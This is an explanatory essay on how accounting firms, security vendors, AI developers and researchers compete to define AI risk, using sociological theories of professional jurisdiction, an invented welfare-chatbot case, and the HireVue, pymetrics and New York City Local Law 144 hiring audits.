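# How consultancies, vendors and AI developers compete to define AI risk

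## Concepts for studying who gets to define a risk

AI assurance is the work of judging whether an AI system, or the organisation that runs it, meets stated criteria, and reporting that judgment to the people who will rely on it. They include companies and public bodies that use AI, their regulators and investors, and the public. The field is young. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, traces the academic literature on auditing AI to a 2014 article and observes that much of the relevant work appeared only in the few years before 2023. Practitioners still disagree about what can go wrong with an AI system and what would count as evidence that it has not, and several groups compete to answer these questions.

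Accounting and consulting firms advise clients on governing AI and sell signed reports on whether a client meets given criteria; Mökander names Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC among the early entrants. Software and security vendors sell tools that scan, filter and log what an AI system does. Industry analysts sell research that helps corporate buyers compare those tools. Certifiers sell certificates stating that a product, person or organisation meets a standard. Insurers sell cover against losses and must judge which losses are likely in order to price it. AI developers train the models, sell access to them and publish their own accounts of the dangers. Specialist evaluators, some of them academics or non-profit organisations, test what the models can do. One firm may do several of these things, sometimes for the same client.

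Sociologists developed most of the concepts for studying such contests from older disputes between psychiatrists and neurologists, lawyers and accountants, and anatomists and phrenologists. These concepts apply fairly well to AI, though not perfectly.

### The parts of a risk vocabulary

A risk vocabulary is the set of categories, thresholds, tests and credentials that people use to describe and judge AI risk. A category names a type of risk, such as bias or data leakage. A threshold sets the maximum acceptable level of that risk. A test produces a result to compare with the threshold, and a credential entitles someone to run the test and have others trust the result.

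Each part brings work to whoever controls it. Once a company accepts a category of risk, it needs a budget and a manager for it, and it tends to call the adviser whose methods fit that category. A strict threshold creates customers for those who sell remedies because more organisations need them, while a lax one spares the firms that would have to pay. The owner of a test can charge for it or design it around a product already on sale. Credentials bring in fees for training and exams and keep competitors out.

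Suppose a state welfare agency puts a chatbot on its website. A contractor built it on a commercial language model, and the software retrieves passages from a folder of policy documents before it answers. An applicant asks, in Spanish, whether owning a car rules out food assistance. The chatbot answers that it does, although the legislature exempted a household's first car four months earlier. The applicant was eligible but never applies. After a newspaper prints the story, agency staff check 10,000 of the chatbot's answers by hand and find 400 wrong (4 percent). The errors include 240 of the 8,000 answers in English (3 percent) and 160 of the 2,000 in Spanish (8 percent).

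A chatbot's result in a risk assessment depends on whether "unequal service" is a category, where the threshold applies and how testers design the test. Suppose a chatbot makes more mistakes in Spanish than in English. It passes if the contract allows up to 5 percent wrong answers overall, but fails if that limit applies to each language separately. If the testers write questions only in English, it passes easily and nobody learns about the Spanish errors. The people who decide these points therefore make much of the judgment before an assessor starts work.

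### Abbott's theory of jurisdiction

Andrew Abbott, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, gives the fullest account of how an expert group gains authority over a problem. *The System of Professions* (1988) describes professions as a system of groups that compete for jurisdiction, meaning a recognised claim to diagnose and treat a certain kind of problem. Earlier sociologists mostly studied one profession at a time and asked whether it had acquired a school, an association, examinations, a licence and a code of ethics. *Professionalism and the Future of Librarianship* (1998) compares this earlier picture to an escalator that carries every occupation up towards the status of law and medicine, and rejects it because licences do not protect an occupation when new knowledge changes its work or rivals take parts of it away.

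Professional work, on this account, has three components: diagnosis, treatment and inference. In diagnosis, the practitioner gathers facts about a case, discards those the profession considers irrelevant, and files the rest under one of the profession's categories. Treatment is the remedy that goes with the category. Inference is the reasoning that connects diagnosis to treatment when the connection is not obvious, and much of a profession's security depends on it. A clerk or a machine can take over if every diagnosis leads to its treatment by rote, but a profession that needs fresh reasoning for every case will struggle to show outsiders that its methods work. A 2019 review that borrows the title of Abbott's book, *The system of professions*, recalls his example of cataloguing, once an esoteric skill of librarians, which passed down to clerical staff after librarians codified it.

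Abstract knowledge allows a group to move into new areas of work. Beauticians can obtain a licence and estate agents can write an ethics code, but neither lets them redefine somebody else's problem as their own. The essay *The professions as an object of study* quotes Abbott's claim that "only a knowledge system governed by abstractions can redefine its problems and tasks". Medicine has such a system, and Abbott's examples of problems it has taken over include alcoholism, obesity and hyperactivity in children. "Risk", "control", "threat" and "alignment" are similarly useful abstractions, each general enough to apply to a technology that did not exist when the group using it first learned its trade.

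The welfare chatbot offers four such groups an opening.

An accountant looks for controls, the checks managers use to make sure things happen as they intend. The imaginary agency has no procedure for updating the policy folder after a change in the law, and nobody has signed for its contents, so the accountant diagnoses a control failure. The accountant infers from one missed update that there are probably others. The treatment is a named owner for the folder, a deadline for updates, a log of approvals and a yearly assurance report.

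A security vendor looks for ways an attacker could get in. It finds that eleven people can add files to the folder. Three of them no longer work for the contractor, and one of those three uploaded the superseded rule. The software treats every file in the folder as trustworthy. The upload was an honest mistake, but an attacker could plant false guidance the same way, so the vendor diagnoses the problem as untrusted content and excessive access. It recommends closing the old accounts and subscribing to a product that scans new files and monitors the software's answers.

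The AI developer's engineers examine the model by rerunning the question. They find that the folder also contained the current rule, but the model drew on the older passage, a kind of mistake it makes more often in Spanish. They diagnose a reliability problem in the model, made worse by a customer who ignored published advice to have a person review answers about benefits. The treatment they recommend is a newer model, better instructions for it, and human review paid for by the agency.

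A discrimination researcher compares how different people are treated, using a type of field experiment that social scientists call an "audit study". Mökander describes the best-known example, in which Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements with similar fictitious résumés under white-sounding and black-sounding names. The white-sounding names drew 50 percent more callbacks. To test the chatbot, the researcher sends it pairs of questions with the same facts in different languages, and identifies the problem as unequal access to a public service. The remedy is to withdraw the Spanish version until its error rate matches that of the English version, staff a telephone line in the meantime, and find and compensate the people whom the chatbot misled.

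All four groups have their facts right. The folder had no owner, too many people could write to it, the model picked the wrong passage, and Spanish speakers fared worse. But each group collected the facts that its own methods could detect, and the agency would spend its money quite differently depending on which diagnosis it accepted. In this invented case, only the researcher's remedy would get the original applicant any food assistance.

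Which diagnosis prevails depends partly on the audience. Cox and Corrall, in *Evolving academic library specialties*, summarise the three arenas in Abbott's theory: law, public opinion and the workplace. Audiences in these arenas may differ. A legislature may require a yearly audit by a licensed accountant, newspaper readers may see the affair as discrimination, and the agency's staff may spend their days looking at the security vendor's dashboard. In workplaces, neighbouring occupations also pick up one another's tasks, which Abbott calls assimilation, so the division of labour on paper can be a poor guide to who does what.

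Contests usually end in a settlement that divides or shares the jurisdiction among the rivals. The simplest kind gives one group full control. One group may also work under another, as when the accountant signs the report and the vendor's tools only collect evidence for it. Two groups may split the problem, with the vendor taking access to the folder and the researcher taking the quality of the answers. A group may keep only a right to advise, or keep control of the underlying theory while others do the daily work. Rivals can also divide the clients, with large agencies hiring an accounting firm and small towns buying a scanner. Abbott describes many untidy results. In his account, American lawyers and accountants fought over who could advise clients on the new income tax until the dispute ended in a draw in the 1920s, and accountants and engineers fought for command of large manufacturing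 companies, but both lost to sales.

Several of the groups that compete over AI risk are not professions in the ordinary sense. Security vendors have no licensing board, and AI developers are companies. Abbott's account leaves room for them because he argues that expertise can reside in things and organisations as well as in people. He regards organisations as the more serious threat to professionals, because when he wrote, products had taken over only the most routine work and could not change themselves. His description of products is now dated. In *How professionals adapt to artificial intelligence*, Faulconbridge, Sarwar and Spring studied mid-sized accounting and law firms in England between 2018 and 2020 and found AI tools already doing part of the analysis that feeds into diagnosis, such as selecting samples for an audit. The professionals rearranged their work around the tools and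 formed new collaborations with other groups.

Other researchers think Abbott overstates competition. Cox and Corrall suspect this emphasis may be a peculiarity of a theory from the 1980s. Gebreiter (2021), in *Accountingization, colonization and hybridization in historical perspective*, describes rivals whose efforts strengthened each other. In British hospitals from the late 1960s to the early 2000s, accountants wanted to make medicine measurable so that they could cost it, while a reforming wing of the medical profession wanted to do so for scientific reasons. Clinical expertise was written into tools such as standard care pathways and gained influence over how the health service ran, though individual doctors lost some of their freedom.

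Two ideas in that study apply to AI. The first, which Gebreiter takes from earlier research on American hospitals, is that a group can challenge a profession by describing the profession's work in outside categories, without claiming to do that work. Accountants priced care by diagnosis group without claiming to treat patients. Similarly, an accountant can classify a chatbot's mistakes as "control failure" without claiming to understand language models. The second idea comes from the sociologist Gil Eyal, who distinguishes the power of experts, which rests on restricting access to what they know, from the power of expertise, which grows as more people use it. A developer that gives its tests away may therefore shape the field more than a certifier that keeps its tests private.

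A more awkward weakness is that the theory can suggest where groups will clash but not which of them will win. The review in *The system of professions* criticizes it for having a great many variables and no formula for weighing them. For AI risk, the theory is therefore more useful for deciding what to look for in the record than for predicting outcomes.

### Boundary work

Before a group can win a jurisdiction, it has to persuade people that its rivals are different in kind and inferior. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn called this boundary work, the effort to draw a line between one's own expertise and that of rivals or outsiders. *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (Gieryn 1983) examines how scientists draw the line between science and everything else in practice, and what they gain by drawing it in one place or another, rather than the philosophers' question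 of what truly separates the two.

The Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in London, wanted public money for science and a place for it in the curriculum. He faced two obstacles, the authority of the Church and the popular belief that practical engineers had built the industrial age without scientists' help. He described science in two ways that were in tension, but both served his purpose. When arguing against religion, he described science as empirical and useful. When arguing against the engineers, he described it as theoretical and pure, a form of culture that needed no practical justification.

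Gieryn identifies three uses of boundary work from this case and two others. Tyndall used it to expand into territory that other groups held. A second use is to monopolise a field by excluding rivals as impostors. Anatomists in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh kept phrenologists, who claimed to read character from the shape of the skull, out of university posts and scientific societies. The third is to protect a group's autonomy by placing blame outside it. In 1982 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences considered whether open research was helping the Soviet military. It separated the production of basic knowledge in universities from its application elsewhere, and attributed the leaks to equipment sales, espionage and illegal trade. But when the panel argued for more generous funding in the same report, it stressed how much basic science contributes to technology.

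All three uses have a counterpart at the welfare agency. The security vendor expands its role by telling the finance office that it tests the live system, while accountants examine documents. The accountant can exclude the discrimination researcher by saying that the paired questions were not an "audit" because they followed no professional standard. The researcher can answer that an audit the client pays for is not independent. The developer protects its autonomy by distinguishing the model, for which it accepts some responsibility, from the customer's decision to use it for benefits advice. This argument closely resembles the Academy's distinction between making knowledge and using it.

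Faulconbridge and colleagues use a later classification that distinguishes three kinds of boundary work. In the competitive kind, rivals draw the boundaries. In the collaborative kind, groups blur or renegotiate the line between them. In the "configurational" kind, an outsider arranges the boundaries for others, as a government procurement office does when it decides that "AI security" and "AI fairness" will be separate contracts. Researchers who study how committees set standards and how analysts name markets describe a similar power.

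### What an audit changes

*The Audit Society* (1997), by the British accounting scholar Michael Power, considers the effect of examining an organisation once someone has won the right to do so. Power called financial auditing a "ritual of verification". As Mökander summarises the argument, auditors do look into possible fraud, but their primary function is to produce comfort.

No auditor can redo all of an organisation's work, so auditors examine a sample of it, along with the organisation's own system of checks. In the 1980s, many financial auditors moved further from verifying past transactions towards assessing the processes a company uses to manage its risks. The organisation responds by producing the policies, minutes, logs and signatures that such an examination needs. This makes it auditable, but whether it also becomes safer depends on how closely the records reflect the work, and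 an organisation under pressure can improve its records much faster than its work. In workplace and food safety, Mökander reports, audits can turn into box-ticking, and the resulting false sense of security can raise the risk of an accident.

Suppose the accountant wins the contract at the welfare agency. A year later the folder has an owner, every update is signed, and the assurance report is clean. The error rate in Spanish is still 8 percent, because most of the mistakes came from how the model chose between passages. Nobody has lied, and the accountant has examined exactly what the contract specified. The agency then puts "independently audited" on its website, and applicants take this to mean that somebody has checked the answers.

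The expectation gap is the difference between what readers think an audit covers and what it actually covers. The term comes from financial auditing, where the public has long expected auditors to catch fraud, while auditors describe their task as giving an opinion on whether the accounts are fairly stated. The gap can be wider for AI because the word "audit" has no settled meaning. Mökander distinguishes technology-oriented audits, which examine a system's outputs in response to different inputs, from process-oriented audits, which examine how its provider manages quality. Both are legitimate and they complement each other, but a reader who sees only the word "audit" cannot tell which kind took place.

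Mökander views ritual more favorably, arguing that regular, transparent procedures can build trust between parties whose interests conflict. This is true of audits that clients can fail. When every client passes, the procedure still builds trust for a while, but that trust is misplaced.

The better reply to Power is that some audits do change conduct, and their features are known. Their criteria are clear enough for both sides to recognise a failure, and the assessor is independent, with no financial or other ties that would bias the conclusion. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested something close to this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random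 group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution. Because the researchers made several changes at once, the result does not isolate the effect of independence. The pollution also had a legal limit and could be measured with an instrument, and many AI risks still lack both a limit and a way to measure them.

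By contrast, Arthur Andersen repeatedly approved the accounts of Enron, an American energy company, before it went bankrupt in December 2001. The scandal drew attention to the other services that accounting firms were selling to companies they audited, and Congress restricted such services the following year. Rules about fees do not remove auditors' practical dependence on the organisations they examine. Safety auditors need those organisations' active cooperation and often struggle to get evidence, a problem that Mökander expects AI auditors to share because of intellectual property and privacy law. The résumé experiment needed no cooperation from employers, which is a large part of its appeal to researchers who want to expose a wrong and have no client to reassure.

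The legislature in the invented case could write the Gujarat features into law. It could pay the assessor itself, have the assessor write the questions, apply the 5 percent ceiling to each language, and suspend any version that fails. The agency could not then pass just by putting its paperwork in order. It would have strong reason to fix the Spanish answers, but less reason to close the departed contractors' accounts, which the criteria don't mention. An audit with precise criteria changes behavior on the points it measures, so the contest over categories matters even when the auditors are honest.

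### What an interest can prove

These theories can help explain why a group promotes a category of risk, but a group's interest in a category doesn't make the category wrong. Consultants may gain from talk of governance, security vendors from talk of attacks, AI developers from talk of dangers that only they have the computers to study, and academic researchers from talk of harms that they know how to measure. Gieryn expressly declines to accuse the scientists in his cases of bad faith, because science really is both pure and applied, and Tyndall chose which truth to emphasise. The Edinburgh anatomists had reputations and posts to protect when they shut out the phrenologists, but the phrenologists were still wrong that bumps on the skull reveal character.

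A group's interests are a reason to ask which evidence it would never have looked for. The accountant at the welfare agency had no reason to send paired questions in two languages, and the discrimination researcher had no reason to ask who had write access to the folder. The agency could have tested whether the accountant was right about the main cause of the errors by removing the outdated documents and checking another 10,000 replies before hiring anyone. If the Spanish error rate had fallen to 3 percent, the control failure would have been the main cause, however much the accountant stood to earn from saying so.

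## Ethics principles, consulting frameworks and the first algorithm audits, 2016–2021

In the second half of the 2010s, people who wrote about the dangers of AI usually called their subject "ethics". In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) trace the technology industry's interest in the word to a run of public crises. These included Cambridge Analytica's part in the 2016 US presidential election and the Brexit referendum, racial bias in facial recognition and in software that assesses defendants before trial, and tools companies developed for the battlefield and immigration enforcement.

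No department or profession clearly owned these problems, which otherwise had little in common. Lawyers could judge whether a product broke the law, and security engineers could judge whether an intruder could get into it, but many of the complaints were about products that were legal and worked as intended. "Ethics" became the label for these remaining problems. One interviewee told Metcalf and colleagues that ethics was whatever lay outside regulation, and that the lack of regulation made the work easier.

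### Eighty-four sets of principles

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 documents that set out principles or guidelines for ethical AI. Organisations released 88 percent of them after 2016. Private companies issued 19, government agencies 18, academic and research institutions nine, and intergovernmental bodies eight. The issuers include Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, the British arms of PwC and Accenture, the Royal College of Physicians and a federation of trade unions. Twenty documents came from the US and 14 from the UK. No African or South American country had issued one of its own.

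The researchers sorted the documents' contents under 11 principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. Sustainability appeared in only 14, so AI's energy use got little attention even at a stage when organizations could add a principle without having to do anything more.

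Although the documents named many of the same principles, Jobin and colleagues conclude that they differ on what the principles mean, why they matter, which issues and people they apply to, and how to carry them out. On transparency, data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. On justice, companies wrote about fairness and unwanted bias much more than about discrimination, the term with a body of law behind it. Few documents defined responsibility, and those that named a responsible party differed on whether it was developers, designers, institutions or "industry". Several company documents stressed the need to build public trust in AI, while a smaller number of documents warned that trust might weaken scrutiny of the people who make AI.

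This is roughly what Abbott's theory of jurisdiction predicts. Under the shared heading, data protection offices recommended the audits they carry out, and software companies recommended the software they write. But most of the principles came with a diagnosis and no treatment. A company could publicly commit to fairness without knowing what its engineers should do differently.

### From principles to a product

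The large accounting and consulting firms sold ways to manage AI risk. PwC launched a "Responsible AI Toolkit" in July 2019 at a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian, China. In *A practical guide to Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published the same year, PwC counted more than 70 documents on AI ethics and conceded that their principles were hard to dispute. It said the difficulty was turning them into everyday decisions.

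PwC's *Leaders need to take responsibility for — and action on — responsible AI practices* (2019), the press release for the launch of its responsible AI toolkit, reports that about 250 executives had completed the firm's diagnostic questionnaire. Only 20 percent had clearly defined processes for identifying AI risks, and 56 percent would find it difficult to explain the cause if their AI did something wrong. Answers to a consultancy's own questionnaire are weak evidence about business in general, but they made a good sales argument for the toolkit, which PwC offered as a way to fill such gaps.

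The guide divides responsible AI into five dimensions. A later web page lists the services PwC offers alongside the toolkit. The list suggests likely matches between the dimensions and PwC's older lines of business, though PwC does not match them itself.

| Dimension | What it covers | Nearest existing service |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Who is accountable, and which controls track performance | Risk management, internal audit training, change management |
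| Ethics and regulation | Turning principles into guidelines for staff, and following new rules | Compliance and legal advice |
| Interpretability and explainability | Explaining a model's decisions to regulators, managers and customers | Data science and model validation |
| Robustness and security | Reliability, safety and protection against attack | Cybersecurity |
| Bias and fairness | Choosing a definition of fairness and reducing unwanted bias | Data science, diversity and inclusion |

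The match is closest for governance, which PwC calls the foundation of the other four. Governance covers who is accountable, which controls are in place and whether results are reproducible, and an accountant could ask the same questions about a payroll system. Bias and explainability fit less well because they require data scientists more than accountants.

On its Australian website, PwC lists six categories of AI risk: performance, security, control, economic, societal and ethical. The economic and societal categories include job losses, the concentration of power in one or a few companies, and the spread of autonomous weapons. PwC's five dimensions cover none of these, presumably because no single client could buy a remedy for them. PwC puts the risk of AI "going rogue" in the control category and advises that AI needs organisation-wide oversight "similar to any other technology". Accountants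 already used the term "control", but researchers who worry about losing control of AI usually mean something much stranger than a gap in oversight.

Other firms did much the same. Deloitte introduced a "Trustworthy AI" framework with six dimensions in August 2020 and offered it to organisations as "a common language".

Roy Suddaby and Royston Greenwood analysed this kind of expansion in *Colonizing Knowledge* (2001), well before the AI frameworks appeared. They argue that large professional firms enter new fields by turning knowledge into a commodity. A firm first writes down what its staff have learned on particular jobs, then removes the details of the original case, and finally adapts the general version for clients in other settings. Junior staff can then deliver work that once needed an experienced specialist, and the firm can sell it in fields where other professions used to give the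 advice. PwC's guide fits this description closely. PwC took principles that philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists had argued over, reduced them to five headings, and offered the result to businesses in every sector.

Heusinkveld and Benders interviewed management consultants for *Contested commodification* and found several obstacles to developing new knowledge products, including the need to win over colleagues before a launch. The owners of a standard product can also lose control of it, as happened with cataloguing in Abbott's example. In its guide, PwC guards against this by promising to tailor the toolkit to each client and to put the principles "in context", which keeps consultants involved.

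### Ethics inside the technology companies

Technology companies also gave the work to their own staff. Metcalf and colleagues call these employees "ethics owners", after the corporate phrase "owning" a project. The researchers interviewed 17 people from companies with more than 1,000 employees and headquarters or sizeable offices in California, and also used documents and their own fieldwork. Two of the 17 were outspoken workers with no supervisory role, and the others led teams or held senior positions.

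Ethics owners could get their companies to listen. They reviewed products, ran workshops and spent a fair amount of paid time criticising their own industry. One translated the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a practical guideline for turning away problematic business customers. But they had little influence over what their companies rewarded. At nearly every meeting the researchers attended, ethics owners discussed how to include some measure of ethics in annual staff reviews. One complained that the incentives were revenue, product launches and clicks. A senior leader in a research division said that colleagues would skip any ethics process that slowed them down without adding value, "because they don't have to".

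Metcalf and colleagues attribute these limits to three beliefs that ethics owners shared, at least in part, with the rest of the industry: that talented technologists are the best judges of technology's problems, that those problems have technical solutions, and that the market decides what is possible. These beliefs favoured checklists, toolkits and software that measures bias, which were familiar to engineers and did not change the business model. A senior management consultant in the study, who had a commercial interest in selling such checks, said that AI would cause no trouble if the data were good, checked for fairness and properly documented.

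Seventeen interviews cannot show how often an ethics owner stopped a harmful product. The researchers point out that companies rarely discuss products they chose not to launch, so outsiders are least likely to see the successes. Companies could see one another's public statements and scandals, and they copied the statements. One engineer admitted that in some cases "the appearance of effort matters more than results".

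Critics called this "ethics washing", by analogy with greenwashing, and a similar charge, "safety-washing", appeared a few years later. In *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018), Ben Wagner argued that companies embraced ethics as a softer alternative to binding rules. Companies could also choose whichever framework suited them. The survey by Jobin and colleagues confirms that they had many to choose from, though one can't infer from a count of documents why a company wrote one.

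Elettra Bietti accepted much of this criticism in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) but thought some critics had gone too far and started to treat ethics as nothing more than the advisory boards and voluntary codes that companies set up in its name. Bietti defended ethics as a way of reasoning about what people ought to do, which helps in judging whether a board, a code or a law is any good. Wagner's complaint depends on such reasoning, since it assumes that companies ought to accept binding rules. This is a good defence of moral philosophy, but it gives little support to the toolkits. Metcalf and colleagues worry that people will take a completed checklist to mean that ethics "has been done", when the questions behind it have no final answer.

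### Two audits of hiring software

An audit could provide firmer evidence than a statement of principles because someone outside the product team would examine a particular system. A 2016 report from the Obama administration encouraged the growth of an algorithm-auditing industry, but the industry was still tiny five years later. Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the auditing company Parity, estimated in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) that there were about 10 to 20 reputable firms. Companies had no duty to hire one. Cathy O'Neil, founder of the consultancy O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), said that lawyers often advised against it because a client that learned of a problem it could not fix would lose "plausible deniability". The field had no standard for what an audit should include, and nondisclosure agreements kept most reports private.

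Hiring software was a natural place to start because vendors were already promoting it as a way to reduce bias. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) examined what vendors disclosed about how they built and checked their assessments. US employment guidelines also supplied a threshold, the four-fifths rule, which treats a selection procedure as having an adverse impact if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. A test that 75 percent of men and 70 percent of women pass easily meets the threshold, with a ratio of 0.93, but so does a test that 50 percent of one group and 41 percent of another pass, with a ratio of 0.82.

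HireVue sold video interviews and automated assessments to employers such as Walmart and Goldman Sachs. It hired ORCAA, which carried out the audit in April and May 2020. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only ready-made assessments for early-career candidates. The software scored recorded interview answers and games for qualities such as adaptability and drive. Employers then invited the highest-ranked candidates to an interview, rejected the lowest-ranked and had a person review the rest. The audit did not cover the custom assessments that HireVue built around a particular client's sales figures or performance reviews.

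ORCAA conducted its audit mainly by asking HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the software could fail and how that would affect them. It then arranged their concerns in a grid, and HireVue drew up tasks to address the most serious ones. According to The Markup, ORCAA did not examine the code or the training data, although HireVue said it had not limited ORCAA's access.

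The audit found that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It also led to the discovery that the share of videos the software set aside for a human to score, about 5 percent overall, differed between ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates more often gave very short answers such as "I don't know". HireVue began scoring short answers by algorithm, which closed the gap in referrals but would have done so whatever scores the candidates then received. HireVue's study of accents was still unfinished, and ORCAA accepted the company's word that it had carried out the other remedies.

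HireVue (2021) published the audit results in January 2021 under a headline about leading the industry in ethical AI. It quoted the "work as advertised" finding and called the audited assessment "a representative use case", though ORCAA had described it as "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. HireVue also announced that it had stopped analysing candidates' faces in new assessments, explaining that visual analysis no longer added much to what language could predict. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, point out that the change followed a formal complaint about HireVue to the US Federal Trade Commission. ORCAA recorded that the phase-out had begun before the audit, so the audit did not prompt it.

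Alex Engler objected in Fast Company that HireVue had quoted only part of the audit report, making a narrow audit look like proof that its many assessments were free of bias. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of the monitoring company Arthur, told The Markup that turning ORCAA's careful analysis into marketing was undermining "the legitimacy of the whole field". HireVue replied that it had made the report public and that its press release specified the use case. O'Neil, the person best placed to correct a misreading of the audit, said she could not comment.

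The two sides also disagree about who set the audit's scope. Birhane and colleagues write that HireVue did. HireVue told The Markup that it would have accepted any type of audit, including one of its whole process, and that ORCAA had asked for a single use case. ORCAA's report partly supports both accounts, since it states that ORCAA encouraged HireVue to pick a "challenging" use case, which left the choice to HireVue. The report ends by praising HireVue for caring about fairness, and HireVue's press release promised further collaboration with ORCAA. None of this shows that ORCAA skewed its findings in HireVue's favor, but readers cannot rule it out.

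The second company, pymetrics, which sold a service for screening job candidates, paid computer scientists at Northeastern University to inspect its source code. The company claimed to test every candidate model against the four-fifths rule and to retrain any that failed until it had one that passed. The researchers checked the code and concluded that it did this. They later described the work in an academic paper written with pymetrics employees. HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) noted that both companies made their full reports available for download, which was unusually open for the time.

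In Mökander's terms, the pymetrics audit was technology-oriented, while ORCAA's leaned towards process. Reading the code can establish that a model passed the company's fairness test, but not whether it picks people who can do the job. ORCAA's interviews raised issues that a four-fifths test for race and gender would miss, such as speech disorders, unfamiliarity with app-style games, and candidates who give up halfway. However, interviews and company documents are weaker evidence than code that software does what its makers believe. Both companies chose and paid their own auditors, the arrangement that produced flattering pollution readings in Gujarat.

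HireVue soon paid Landers Workforce Science to audit its use of industrial and organisational psychology. The audit, which HireVue released in April 2021, found that the company generally met or exceeded industry standards for high-stakes assessments. HireVue could now cite one auditor that had assessed its product for fairness and another that had assessed its use of psychology.

### Which audits changed anything

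Birhane and colleagues compared audits by their effects, which ranged from press coverage to fines and the withdrawal of a system. They gathered 341 academic audit studies from computing conferences between 2018 and 2022, alongside examples from journalism, civil society, government, law firms, consultancies and corporate reports.

Journalism had the greatest impact. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup helped end a formula for allocating liver transplants that favoured rich, urban patients. They also contributed to a legal settlement requiring Facebook to stop using a special audience tool for housing advertisements. Civil society groups often got results through the courts. The American Civil Liberties Union, for instance, won an injunction in Idaho against algorithmic welfare cuts for people with developmental disabilities. Among government bodies, the UK's Information Commissioner's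 Office fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data, while the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published influential guidance but could not enforce it.

Academic audits rarely included a demand for concrete change, and their effects were often unclear. Of the abstracts about products, models or algorithms, 32.5 percent mentioned some form of "bias" but only 14 percent mentioned "accountability". *Gender Shades*, a study of facial recognition that named companies such as IBM and Microsoft, was an exception and led to improvements in the products it tested. The researchers found little evidence that the consultancies ORCAA, Eticas and BABL AI had a direct impact, apart from some indirect influence by ORCAA on White House policy.

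This ranking needs some caution, partly because only the academic studies came from a systematic search. The researchers picked the other examples themselves, several for their prominence. Newspapers also publicise the effects of their investigations, whereas a consultant who persuades a client to drop a bad product has usually signed a confidentiality agreement. The study is therefore better evidence that journalists' audits can work than that consultants' audits fail.

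Birhane and colleagues doubt that the type of auditor matters most. Audits had more effect when they named a target, described a specific harm and demanded a specific response, and the researchers cite the HireVue audit as one that critics found too general to support any such demand. But an auditor's position affects how specific it can be. A newspaper can name a company without its consent, and the UK regulator can fine one. ORCAA could give HireVue a list of tasks but had to rely on the company's own report that it had completed them.

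## Laws that required audits and the auditors who interpreted them, 2021–2025

HireVue and pymetrics had decided for themselves whether to have an audit, whom to hire and what the audit would cover. New York City's Local Law 144, passed in late 2021, removed some of this discretion. The city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere, so the law applies to employers that use certain software to choose among candidates for jobs or promotions. They must get a yearly "bias audit" from an independent auditor, publish a summary of the results on their websites, and tell candidates that software will assess them. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

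New York's law took effect in July 2023 after two postponements. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first in the world to require companies to commission and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. Earlier auditors had chosen their own methods, but under this law a "bias audit" meant producing a table of ratios.

### How the ratio works

The auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the software moves forward. If 200 men and 150 women apply for a job and the software advances 80 men and 45 women, the selection rates are 40 percent for men and 30 percent for women. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the rate of the most-selected group to get its impact ratio. For women this is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. The auditor does the same for race and ethnicity, and then for every combination of sex and race or ethnicity.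 The racial and ethnic categories are the ones employers use to report their workforce to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law. With seven of these categories, one audit can contain 23 ratios.

For tools that score candidates without selecting any, the auditor uses a scoring rate, the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. That works well if employers interview the top half. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues point out in *Auditing the Audits* (2025) that employers set their own cut-offs, and the ratio between groups' rates at the median can differ from the ratio at a higher one. If 100 men and 100 women take a test and 50 of each score above the median, the ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and they include 15 men and five women, the ratio at that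 cut-off is 0.33.

A ratio of 0.75 falls short of the four-fifths rule, under which federal agencies ask employers to justify any ratio below 0.8. The rule is a rough guide, and an employer can break the law with a ratio above 0.8 or defend one below it. Local Law 144 does not use the threshold. An employer whose software scores 0.75 must publish the figure and may then keep using the software. The council hoped that publicity would lead candidates to avoid biased tools, employers to worry about their reputations, and vendors to compete to build fairer products.

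This gave employers a good reason not to publish. The EEOC or a rejected candidate's lawyer would want to use the figure the city asks for as evidence, and no federal agency has promised leniency to employers who disclose it. Wright and colleagues put the city's maximum fine for one continuing violation at $547,500 a year and note that a federal case can cost an employer much more.

The calculation also covers only race, ethnicity and sex, leaving out disability, age, pregnancy and religion. Auditors may omit any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, because ratios based on a few people can vary widely by chance. That reason is statistically sound, but the omitted groups are mostly Indigenous, and the public learns nothing about how the software treats those applicants. The table doesn't show whether the software picks people who can do the job. It also lacks a comparable figure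 for human recruiters, so a candidate who sees a ratio of 0.75 can't tell whether asking for a human would be any better.

### Why a missing audit need not be a violation

The law applies only to software that "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment. The city's rules define this as relying on the software's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore buy the same product and only one will need an audit, depending on how each describes its own hiring process.

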